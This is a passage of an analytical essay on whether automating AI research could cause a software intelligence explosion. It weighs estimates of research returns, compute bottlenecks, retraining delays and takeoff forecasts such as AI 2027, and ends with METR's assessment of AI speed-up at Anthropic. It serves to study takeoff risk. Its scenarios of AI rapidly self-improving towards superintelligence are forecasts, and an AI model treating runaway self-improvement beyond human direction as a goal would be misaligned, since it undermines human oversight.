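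Kwa isn't reassured by the smaller gain, because compute is growing too. It triples every year, which on Greenblatt's exponents multiplies the effective research input by about 1.6 annually, before counting AI labour. Kwa calculates that eight times the compute and a research speed-up of 3.5 would together raise the pace of AI research about fivefold, though AI labour alone would only double it. This calculation ignores the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

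### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert expects the losses to keep progress close to linear. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement as he defines it. The loop has to be closed, each model has to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process can't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

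Faster research work yields a smaller gain partly because agents can automate only a narrow part of research. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. Lambert thinks the best researchers earn their reputations by making many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the work on a model after its large training run) is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at anything else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the choice of model designs and settings but never changed his job.

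Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), gives an example from Tülu 3, a language model he worked on. The team found that a small set of artificial data meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this lucky and doubts that anyone could have found it by steadily raising a score.

Lambert also expects sharply diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from supervising three or four of them, and a few people can make good use of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. He doesn't think having a model supervise the agents would solve this, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. This is the duplication penalty in Jones's equation, and it may be worse for models than for human researchers, who have different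 backgrounds.

Company politics is a smaller source of friction. Research leaders decide which projects get compute, and Lambert thinks they're unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars on experiments without people involved. The automated improvements he had in mind cost less than a million dollars a day.

Lambert uses the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, to argue that these frictions will keep progress nearly linear. Allen argued that further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better. Lambert sees recent progress as a series of S-curves, each of which felt exponential at first. Larger models brought one jump by 2023, and models that reason at length before answering brought another by 2025. He expects automated engineering to bring a third, but he treats its benefit as a fixed increase in the rate and scale of experiments.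 After that, he expects AI to take over routine model research, and he sees no obvious next stage without a discovery that opens a new approach.

These arguments support a smaller gain better than they support linear progress. In the growth exponent, narrow automation lowers the share of research labour that feeds back (s), and duplication lowers λ. With s at one third, λ at 0.5 and constant staff and chips, progress would be linear only if β, the exponent for rising difficulty, were about 1.17. Nearly all of the slowdown would therefore have to come from the complexity brake, and Lambert's main support for it is a study finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Even with β that high, growing staff and chip supplies would make progress faster than linear. Lambert also doesn't specify a scale for progress, and a straight line on one scale can be an exponential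 on another, as with chess ratings.

In his 2025 essay, Lambert predicted a lot of progress but no "obvious acceleration". METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled counts against that prediction, though a one-time increase to a faster but steady pace would still fit his later essay.

### Automating the bottleneck

Amdahl's law limits the gain only while the slow tasks stay slow, and a task that is a bottleneck one year can be partly automated the next. At Anthropic, for example, human code reviewers had become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now eases their load by reading proposed changes before they go in. When the company tested it on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website, leaving most for people to catch.

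Speeding up the last few tasks also adds more to progress than speeding up the earlier ones. In the illustration, a tenfold gain on 80% of tasks raised total progress to 1.4 times its old rate. If AI also sped up the remaining fifth tenfold, research work would go ten times faster, algorithmic progress 3.2 times and total progress 2.1 times. A modest overall gain today is therefore weak evidence that the gain will stay modest. Duplicated effort and the unchanged growth in compute would still keep total progress far below ten times its old rate.

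The hardest task to automate may be choosing what to work on. To look for signs of this ability, Anthropic selected 129 real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. It showed models the work up to the poor choice and asked for the next step, and another copy of Claude judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at spotting a wrong turn during an investigation, but that ability falls short of deciding which investigation to start.

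Anthropic argues that AI could do without great judgement for a long time. Ideas that change the whole approach arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If people spend their time on the small part of the work that involves setting direction and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before. Lambert would reply that people's capacity to steer runs out first. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic over the following twelve months. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that it was not confident in that assessment, which had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

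## Do rising difficulty and limited compute cancel the feedback?

The feedback could fade even if AI systems did all of the research. The difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the supply of AI labour, or the systems might lack the compute to test their ideas. Economists have tried to measure both effects, mostly with data from years when people did nearly all the research.

### Measuring rising difficulty

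Rising difficulty outweighs the feedback if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

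If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into the first eight months. Progress breaks even at r = 1, when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. In the first case r is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7.

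Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research on its own, because r also describes how much software improves when people put in more work. The simplest way is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought tries this for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while figures for American programming jobs and computer science degrees suggest that effort grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though Forethought considers this estimate especially uncertain.

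*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), written for Epoch AI, surveys more careful ways to fit Jones's equation to data and warns that practical problems can make the results "highly uncertain or unreliable". Forethought collects Epoch's estimates of r for several fields. In computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best option under a set of constraints) and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Forethought gives the vision result the most weight because the other fields are less like frontier AI.

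Forethought then adjusts for what these numbers leave out. The vision estimate covers only training efficiency, but developers also improve models after training and make them run faster. These gains multiply together, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while compute was growing quickly, and a loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not have that help. Allowing for this lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

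The pace of progress varies widely across that range. Suppose that efficiency takes a month to double when AI takes over all of the research. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Including the first doubling, that is still a roughly thirtyfold gain in a little under a year, which Forethought compares to the current yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined. With r at 3, above the adjusted range but inside the original one, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

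### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

More recent estimates haven't settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1.

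Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort, though. Many language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and came largely from work on computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, while counting all AI papers includes much research that never helped language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 85% a year, compute at 130% and the training efficiency of language models at 110%. Compute seems to account for roughly two thirds of what companies spend on research, so total research input grew by about ⅔ × 130 + ⅓ × 85 = 115% a year. Dividing 110 by 115 gives an r of about 0.96.

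So r for the same technology is 1.9 or just under 1, depending on how one counts the effort. The second figure has a spillover problem too, because OpenAI draws on academic research. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including universities would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Both calculations also use an average rate of software progress, which could hide a change of pace such as the one reasoning models may have brought.

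The growth of compute is a more serious problem for applying these numbers to a closed loop. Some methods bring large gains only when a developer trains with a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings fairly small gains with less compute. In historical data, the large gain is counted as the researchers' work, although they could not have got it without the extra chips. Each increase in scale may also have made new easy improvements available, and a fixed stock of chips would prevent that.

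It's also unclear which kind of efficiency to measure. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses, but the estimates for AI are based on the compute used to train models. Nobody knows whether research has similar returns for both.

Even a reliable value of r would not determine how quickly progress accelerates, because the speed also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate that software progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers become more productive as their numbers grow. With the same r but λ = 1, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two years. At λ = 0.5, which allows for a good deal of duplicated work, it takes more than three and a half years. That is still dramatic, but it leaves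 much more time to notice what is happening.

### Could the loop converge?

All of these calculations hold r constant, but r could fall as AI improves. Suppose many copies of a model design a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability. Copies of the successor add another 5 points, and the next generation adds 2.5. If the gains keep halving, ability would approach but never pass a level 20 points above where it started, even though every model is better at research than the one before. This happens when the effort needed for each improvement rises faster than ability.

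An r below 1 slows growth but sets no ceiling on efficiency. Convergence is a stronger claim, because efficiency levels off only if r falls towards zero.

There are some reasons to expect r to fall as models approach the level of the best researchers. Models learn much of what they know from human-written text, which contains few examples of thinking beyond the human level. The supply of text is also limited, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the stock of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Feedback loops also usually reach a limit. For example, better chips run better chip-design software, but that loop has never produced runaway progress in chips.

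But a limit matters only if it is close. Forethought sees no good reason to think the limit is just above human level, since people vary widely in ability and humanity keeps gaining from specialisation and a larger population. The first AI system able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses before adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for more efficient learning.

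AI does not have to depend on human text either. Mathematicians learn from one another's proofs, and a large population of AI systems could do something similar. Developers already train models on the models' own successful attempts at mathematics and coding problems, where a computer can check the answer. This may work well for much of AI research, where an agent can make a change and measure the result, but less well in subjects such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

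The convergence argument persuades me that an explosion isn't inevitable, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely one is, because nobody has a good way to estimate where the ceiling is.

### When ideas have to wait for chips

A fully automated AI company would have an enormous supply of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Those researchers would still need compute for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of one input holds back research less when other inputs can better substitute for it.

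That is again the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and experiment compute. Suppose a company gets a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips for experiments. The new researchers could choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop a run once its result is clear. If this works well, labour can replace a lot of compute and σ is high. If every idea needs its own large test, the extra researchers mostly add to the queue of experiments waiting for compute, and σ is close to 0.

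With labour L and experiment compute K both starting at 1 and having equal weight, a standard formula for research output is:

output = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the gain from adding labour has a maximum, but it can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a value equivalent to σ = 0.83 and finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. Such a bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after years of progress had happened in months. Guessing that researchers working a hundred times faster would get results about ten times faster implies a σ of around 1.

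The same Forethought article quotes Epoch's complaint that there was no good estimate of this parameter. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, then compute and labour can probably substitute for each other fairly easily.

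Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, so the two inputs substitute for each other well. At that value, a shortage of experiment compute would not by itself prevent an explosion, and the outcome would depend on whether r is above 1.

Their alternative model assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest training run. What counts then is the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can afford. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes ten times bigger. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size now costs five times as much. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages at the four companies, which nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they couldn't replace large experiments with more staff. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable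 from zero. (A true value below zero is impossible in the model.)

With σ below 1, an explosion on fixed compute would require β to be negative, meaning that new ideas would have to become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The two answers use data from the same companies and years, but differ because they make different assumptions about what an experiment has to look like. The data can't show which assumption is right. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

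This also makes it hard to choose between the models by how well they fit. The second explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, compared with 86% for the first, but we should expect a close fit because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, which puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. Whitfill and Wu treat the change in the estimate as evidence against their own baseline, since adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if the baseline were correct. The overlap weakens that argument too, because it alone could have changed the estimate.

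A better test would be to measure how well small experiments predict results at the frontier. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, an ability like this lets a company run more experiments, but the ability has to keep improving to relieve the bottleneck permanently. Automated researchers might be able to keep improving it. They could also concentrate on areas where experiments need little compute, such as prompting and software tools for existing models.

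More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a researcher can run twice as many tests at that level. The effective supply of experiments would then grow along with AI labour, and an r above 1 could be enough for an explosion even with a low σ. This argument fails if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because the same method also lets the company train a better frontier model, and the next test has to be more ambitious to match.

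Ho and Whitfill work through the intermediate case, σ = 1. When compute accounts for two thirds of research input and its supply is fixed, more AI labour affects only the remaining third, so the effective r is a third of the original. Their central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1. They argue that further statistical work on the same data would add little, and suggest experiments such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements each group finds.

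### While people still do part of the research

Nearly all of these estimates assume that AI does every research task, so an r above 1 does not imply a takeoff while people still do essential work. In the simple model of assisted research, the feedback can sustain growth on its own only if s, the fraction of research input that feeds back, is at least 1/r. If r is 1.4, s must be at least 71%. If experiment compute accounts for two thirds of research input, s could not exceed one third, so r would need to be at least 3.

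Below that threshold, rising difficulty and limited compute weaken the feedback in this model but don't cancel it. When staff and chips grow steadily, AI labour multiplies the long-run growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − s × r). If AI provides half of labour's contribution, so that s is one sixth, growth would be about 30% faster with r at 1.4 and about 13% faster with r at 0.7.

The share of research that AI can do is also changing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this change without assuming full automation. It separates capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on tasks it has already mastered. The usual approach treats research labour as a single quantity, which Tadepalli finds implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could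 do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Some tasks always remain for people in this model, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

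People can also concentrate on the remaining tasks. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another (σ = 0.61). With unlimited compute, automating 80% of tasks could then raise research output up to about 62-fold, compared with at most fivefold under Amdahl's law. Hard-to-automate work is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, as long as AI keeps taking over more tasks.

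Tadepalli measures how fast that happens using METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months. The calculation assumes that task lengths are distributed so that each doubling of the horizon shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by the same proportion. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion requires both to be above 1, which happened in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random.

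That 49% depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

The model covers the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments. If Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction also applied here, the central estimate for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36.

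## How long does one turn of the loop take?

In Jones's equation, feedback is continuous, so any gain in efficiency adds to research labour at once. But a real company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before the model can help find the next improvement. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

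An epidemic's speed depends on how many people each patient infects (the reproduction number) and how soon. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number for AI research. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The speed of progress also depends on how long each cycle takes. If each cycle doubles a model's ability, a thousandfold gain takes ten cycles, which is ten years if a cycle lasts a year and ten months if it lasts a month. The paper also finds that cycle length starts to limit the feedback once research is very productive.

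### What fills a turn

A full turn of the software loop starts with ideas and experiments and ends with a new base model, the model that comes out of the large training run. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month at a leading company. A large training run uses most of the compute, and teams of researchers share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller ones in between to catch bugs. Ideas that do well go into bigger tests, and the best are used in the large run.

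In 2025, a large training run took about three months, while one to two years passed between frontier models, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). After the run, the company post-trains and tests the model, and then its researchers have to start using it. The stages overlap because research continues while a model trains.

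More recent releases have come faster. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests of coding and research judgement date from May 2025, November 2025 and April 2026, about half a year apart. But a release isn't necessarily a full turn of the loop, because a company can release the same base model again with better post-training. Ord suggests governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, both for large training runs and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

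By Amdahl's law, the training run increasingly limits the pace of the loop as other work speeds up. Suppose a turn takes twelve months, including three for the run. If AI made everything else ten times faster, the other nine months would shrink to about four weeks, and the turn would take just under four months. The run would take up more than three quarters of that time.

Other turns keep the same base model. A round of post-training can take days to months. Changes to a model's scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and other software around it, can take effect within seconds. Ord doubts that such a quick loop could produce much progress by itself. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably find some improvements and then run out, because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research.

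### Loops that run through chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software loop from two slower ones. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories.

| What a turn improves | Main source of delay | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
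| Scaffold around a fixed model | Designing and trying out changes | Seconds or more |
| Post-training of a fixed base model | Further training | Days to months |
| Base model | Research and the large training run | 3 months for the run, 1–2 years between frontier models in 2025 |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making new chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Building factories | Years |

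Some hardware turns are even slower. Ord gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, whose successor could take decades to design.

Forethought expects AI to take over software first, then chip technology, then chip production. AI companies can study their own researchers' work and produce the training data they need. Chip designers rely more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and they have to test their ideas on physical hardware. Production also needs advanced robots.

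The slower loops might nevertheless be stronger. Forethought's very rough estimates, which leave out obstacles such as regulation, put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. In the past, each doubling of hardware research effort produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar could buy. And if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build.

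So a software loop that stalls might only postpone an explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, all three loops run together. The long delays initially hold progress to roughly its 2020–2024 pace, but AI's effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster. In another, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly until the chip loops catch up.

### What happens when turns stop getting shorter

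Ord proves that ability can't have a vertical asymptote unless the time per turn falls towards zero. If every turn takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is also finite, however quickly the gains grow. The formula k × A^p produces an asymptote when p is above 1 only because feedback in the formula is instant.

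Suppose each turn takes four months and raises ability from A to A + A². Starting at 1, ability would rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million after 20 months. If feedback were continuous, a growth rate of A² would make ability infinite in a finite time. With four-month turns, ability would always stay finite, but its growth would still be hard to manage.

Progress can reach an asymptote only if the lengths of all the turns add up to a finite total. Turns of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, shorten too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Turns of ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, would all fit into one year. The gains must also add up to infinity, but they can shrink from turn to turn, as gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on do. An asymptote therefore depends much more on shortening the turns than on getting more from each one.

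A shrinking doubling time is not enough. In the A + A² example, ability doubles ever faster, but each turn still takes four months.

Suppose that each turn doubles ability and the first takes four months. If every turn takes that long, ability grows exponentially, eightfold each year. If each turn is 20% shorter than the last, they take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months. If no turn can take less than one month, the growth rate rises for about 16 months, during which seven turns finish. After that, ability doubles every month, so growth is exponential again, and four times as steep on a logarithmic chart as at the start.

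| Length of turns | Ability at month 12 | Month 16 | Month 20 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 months | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 20% shorter each time, minimum 1 month | 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| 20% shorter each time, no minimum | 16 | 128 | Infinite | – |

The curves with and without a minimum turn length are identical for the first 16 months. During that time, someone watching the models improve couldn't tell which curve progress was following without knowing how much further developers could shorten the turns.

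The example also assumes that a shorter turn still doubles ability. But a company that cuts its training run from four months to one loses three quarters of the computation, unless it uses more chips. Better methods can make up for the loss, but then they don't also make the model more capable.

### Does retraining block an explosion?

Tom Davidson used this trade-off to test the objection that AI can't improve explosively if every new generation needs months of training from scratch. He concluded in a rough research note for Forethought that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

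Davidson estimates that after AI takes over all of the research, software efficiency would have to double about five times before software progress ran twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To run the whole loop twice as fast, a company also has to halve its training time. It can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining makes a bigger difference in extreme scenarios, where a loop that would otherwise need one doubling needs two. The calculation assumes that companies can keep spreading a shorter run across enough chips. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

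His spreadsheet model gives a bigger delay. It starts just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI that can do all AI research, with algorithms improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. If software has to double three times before the pace doubles, efficiency goes to infinity in about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. With 4.3 doublings, the closest case to his best guess of five, the times are 8 and 27 months. If the initial run takes 30 days instead, the times with retraining fall to 10 and 16 months. Waiting for training may not explain the whole difference, because the version with retraining also uses half its compute for training instead of research.

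In the spreadsheet model, training still takes about three months when full automation arrives, while in the simpler calculation companies have been shortening their runs as research sped up. If AI assists researchers for a long time before full automation, the simpler calculation is more realistic, and a closed loop could start with shorter turns and accelerate sooner. Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless runs have already shrunk to about a month or improvements that don't require full retraining turn out to be large.

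### How quick and how large?

In a 2025 analysis of how fast and large a software explosion might be, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r, the returns to research effort, at about 1.2. Forethought gives their range as 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a loop that slows sharply and one that explodes.

Forethought roughly estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. Learning as efficiently as a person does would make it about 100,000 times more efficient, and improvements beyond the human brain might contribute another factor of ten million. If past trends held, the total gain would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Forethought also suggests that effective compute could, in theory, double at most about once a day, compared with about once every three months in recent years.

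As a rough guide, suppose that efficiency takes a month to double when AI takes over the research, that r stays constant, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). At r = 1.2, a trillionfold gain takes about nine months, even with the speed limit. At r = 3.6, it takes about three and a half months. At r = 0.4, a sixteenfold gain takes nearly three years. Retraining would slow the quick cases, and returns would probably fall as efficiency nears its physical limits. The calculation starts with AI doing all the research, so it doesn't cover the stage when AI assists human researchers. Ord notes that Davidson and Houlden can also model a mixture of human and AI labour, with AI's share rising as it becomes more efficient.

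### Two takeoff forecasts

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, according to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. People and AI share the research during this period, and AI's share grows. Davidson expected AI to become far better than human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks within 1 to 12 months of reaching 100%. AI might take over all AI research before it could do every other job, so the people directing that research could become unnecessary somewhat before the three years are over.

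The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and Davidson ran it many times with randomly chosen values. His value for bottlenecks was equivalent to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.67, so extra AI labour can only partly replace other inputs. Astral Codex Ten found it hard to remove the explosion by changing a single parameter, unless the change made extra workers almost useless or bottlenecks extremely severe.

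A rough example on the blog shows why the last stage is so short. If 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose rising difficulty increases this a hundredfold, to 4 million, by the time AI can do everything. A company that spent four months training such an AI could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the chips it used for training. In the example, the next doubling takes about a month, though dividing the work by the number of copies gives two weeks. Another four-month training run would take much longer than either, so the copies would need to benefit from better software without a full retraining, or the company would need to shorten its runs.

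Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. They start at a later stage, with AI that can do the coding for AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run as many copies. They assume that this AI arrives in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow afterwards.

| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time to next milestone with human researchers only |
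|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

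At the superhuman coder stage, human scientists still choose the experiments and manage large teams of agents. The median forecast for this assisted stage is about four months. AI does all the research once it reaches the superhuman AI researcher stage, and superintelligence follows about nine months later. Those nine months fall within Davidson's range of 1 to 12 months, so the forecasts differ more about the assisted stage than about what happens after it. Much of that difference comes from where each forecast starts, since AI that outperforms the best coders could probably do much more than 20% of cognitive tasks.

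The speed-ups for the later milestones depend heavily on judgement. To get from much faster coding to a fivefold speed-up in research, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied guesses about several benefits, such as smaller experiments and less wasted compute. The same method gave a 417-fold speed-up for the superhuman AI researcher, which they considered too high. They chose 25-fold instead, based largely on small surveys, including one of eight current or former employees of AI companies and another of five. They also took the high result as a reason to think the superhuman coder's speed-up might be less than fivefold.

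The last steps also require very short turns. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for the time from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence is 0.16 years, or about two months, which is shorter than a large training run in 2025. They argue that a company can use better algorithms almost immediately to train better models. But for their forecast to hold, training would have to become much shorter, or much of the gain would have to come from post-training and scaffolds.

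The starting date was also somewhat early. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, though almost everyone on the team still thought the scenario's year was one of the most likely. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later pushed the full automation of coding back by about three to five years, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

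## Has AI assistance already sped up AI progress?

The speed of the assisted stage, in which people still direct the work, depends on how much AI speeds up progress. For most of 2026, outsiders had little evidence of this beyond the developers' own statements. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is plausible, but the public can check only part of METR's reasoning.

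### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. Donations fund METR's work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

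Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for its unreleased models, the compute used for different kinds of training, and a history of efficiency gains. It also shared headcounts, records of which employees had contributed to which advances, surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping, and spending on AI agents over time. thezvi quotes the full list, along with METR's remark that Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive.

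In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published version. METR wrote roughly a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should, and that even the people who saw everything were unsure how to combine the evidence.

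Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell which reason carried more weight. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how it stands against its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

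### Measuring the pace

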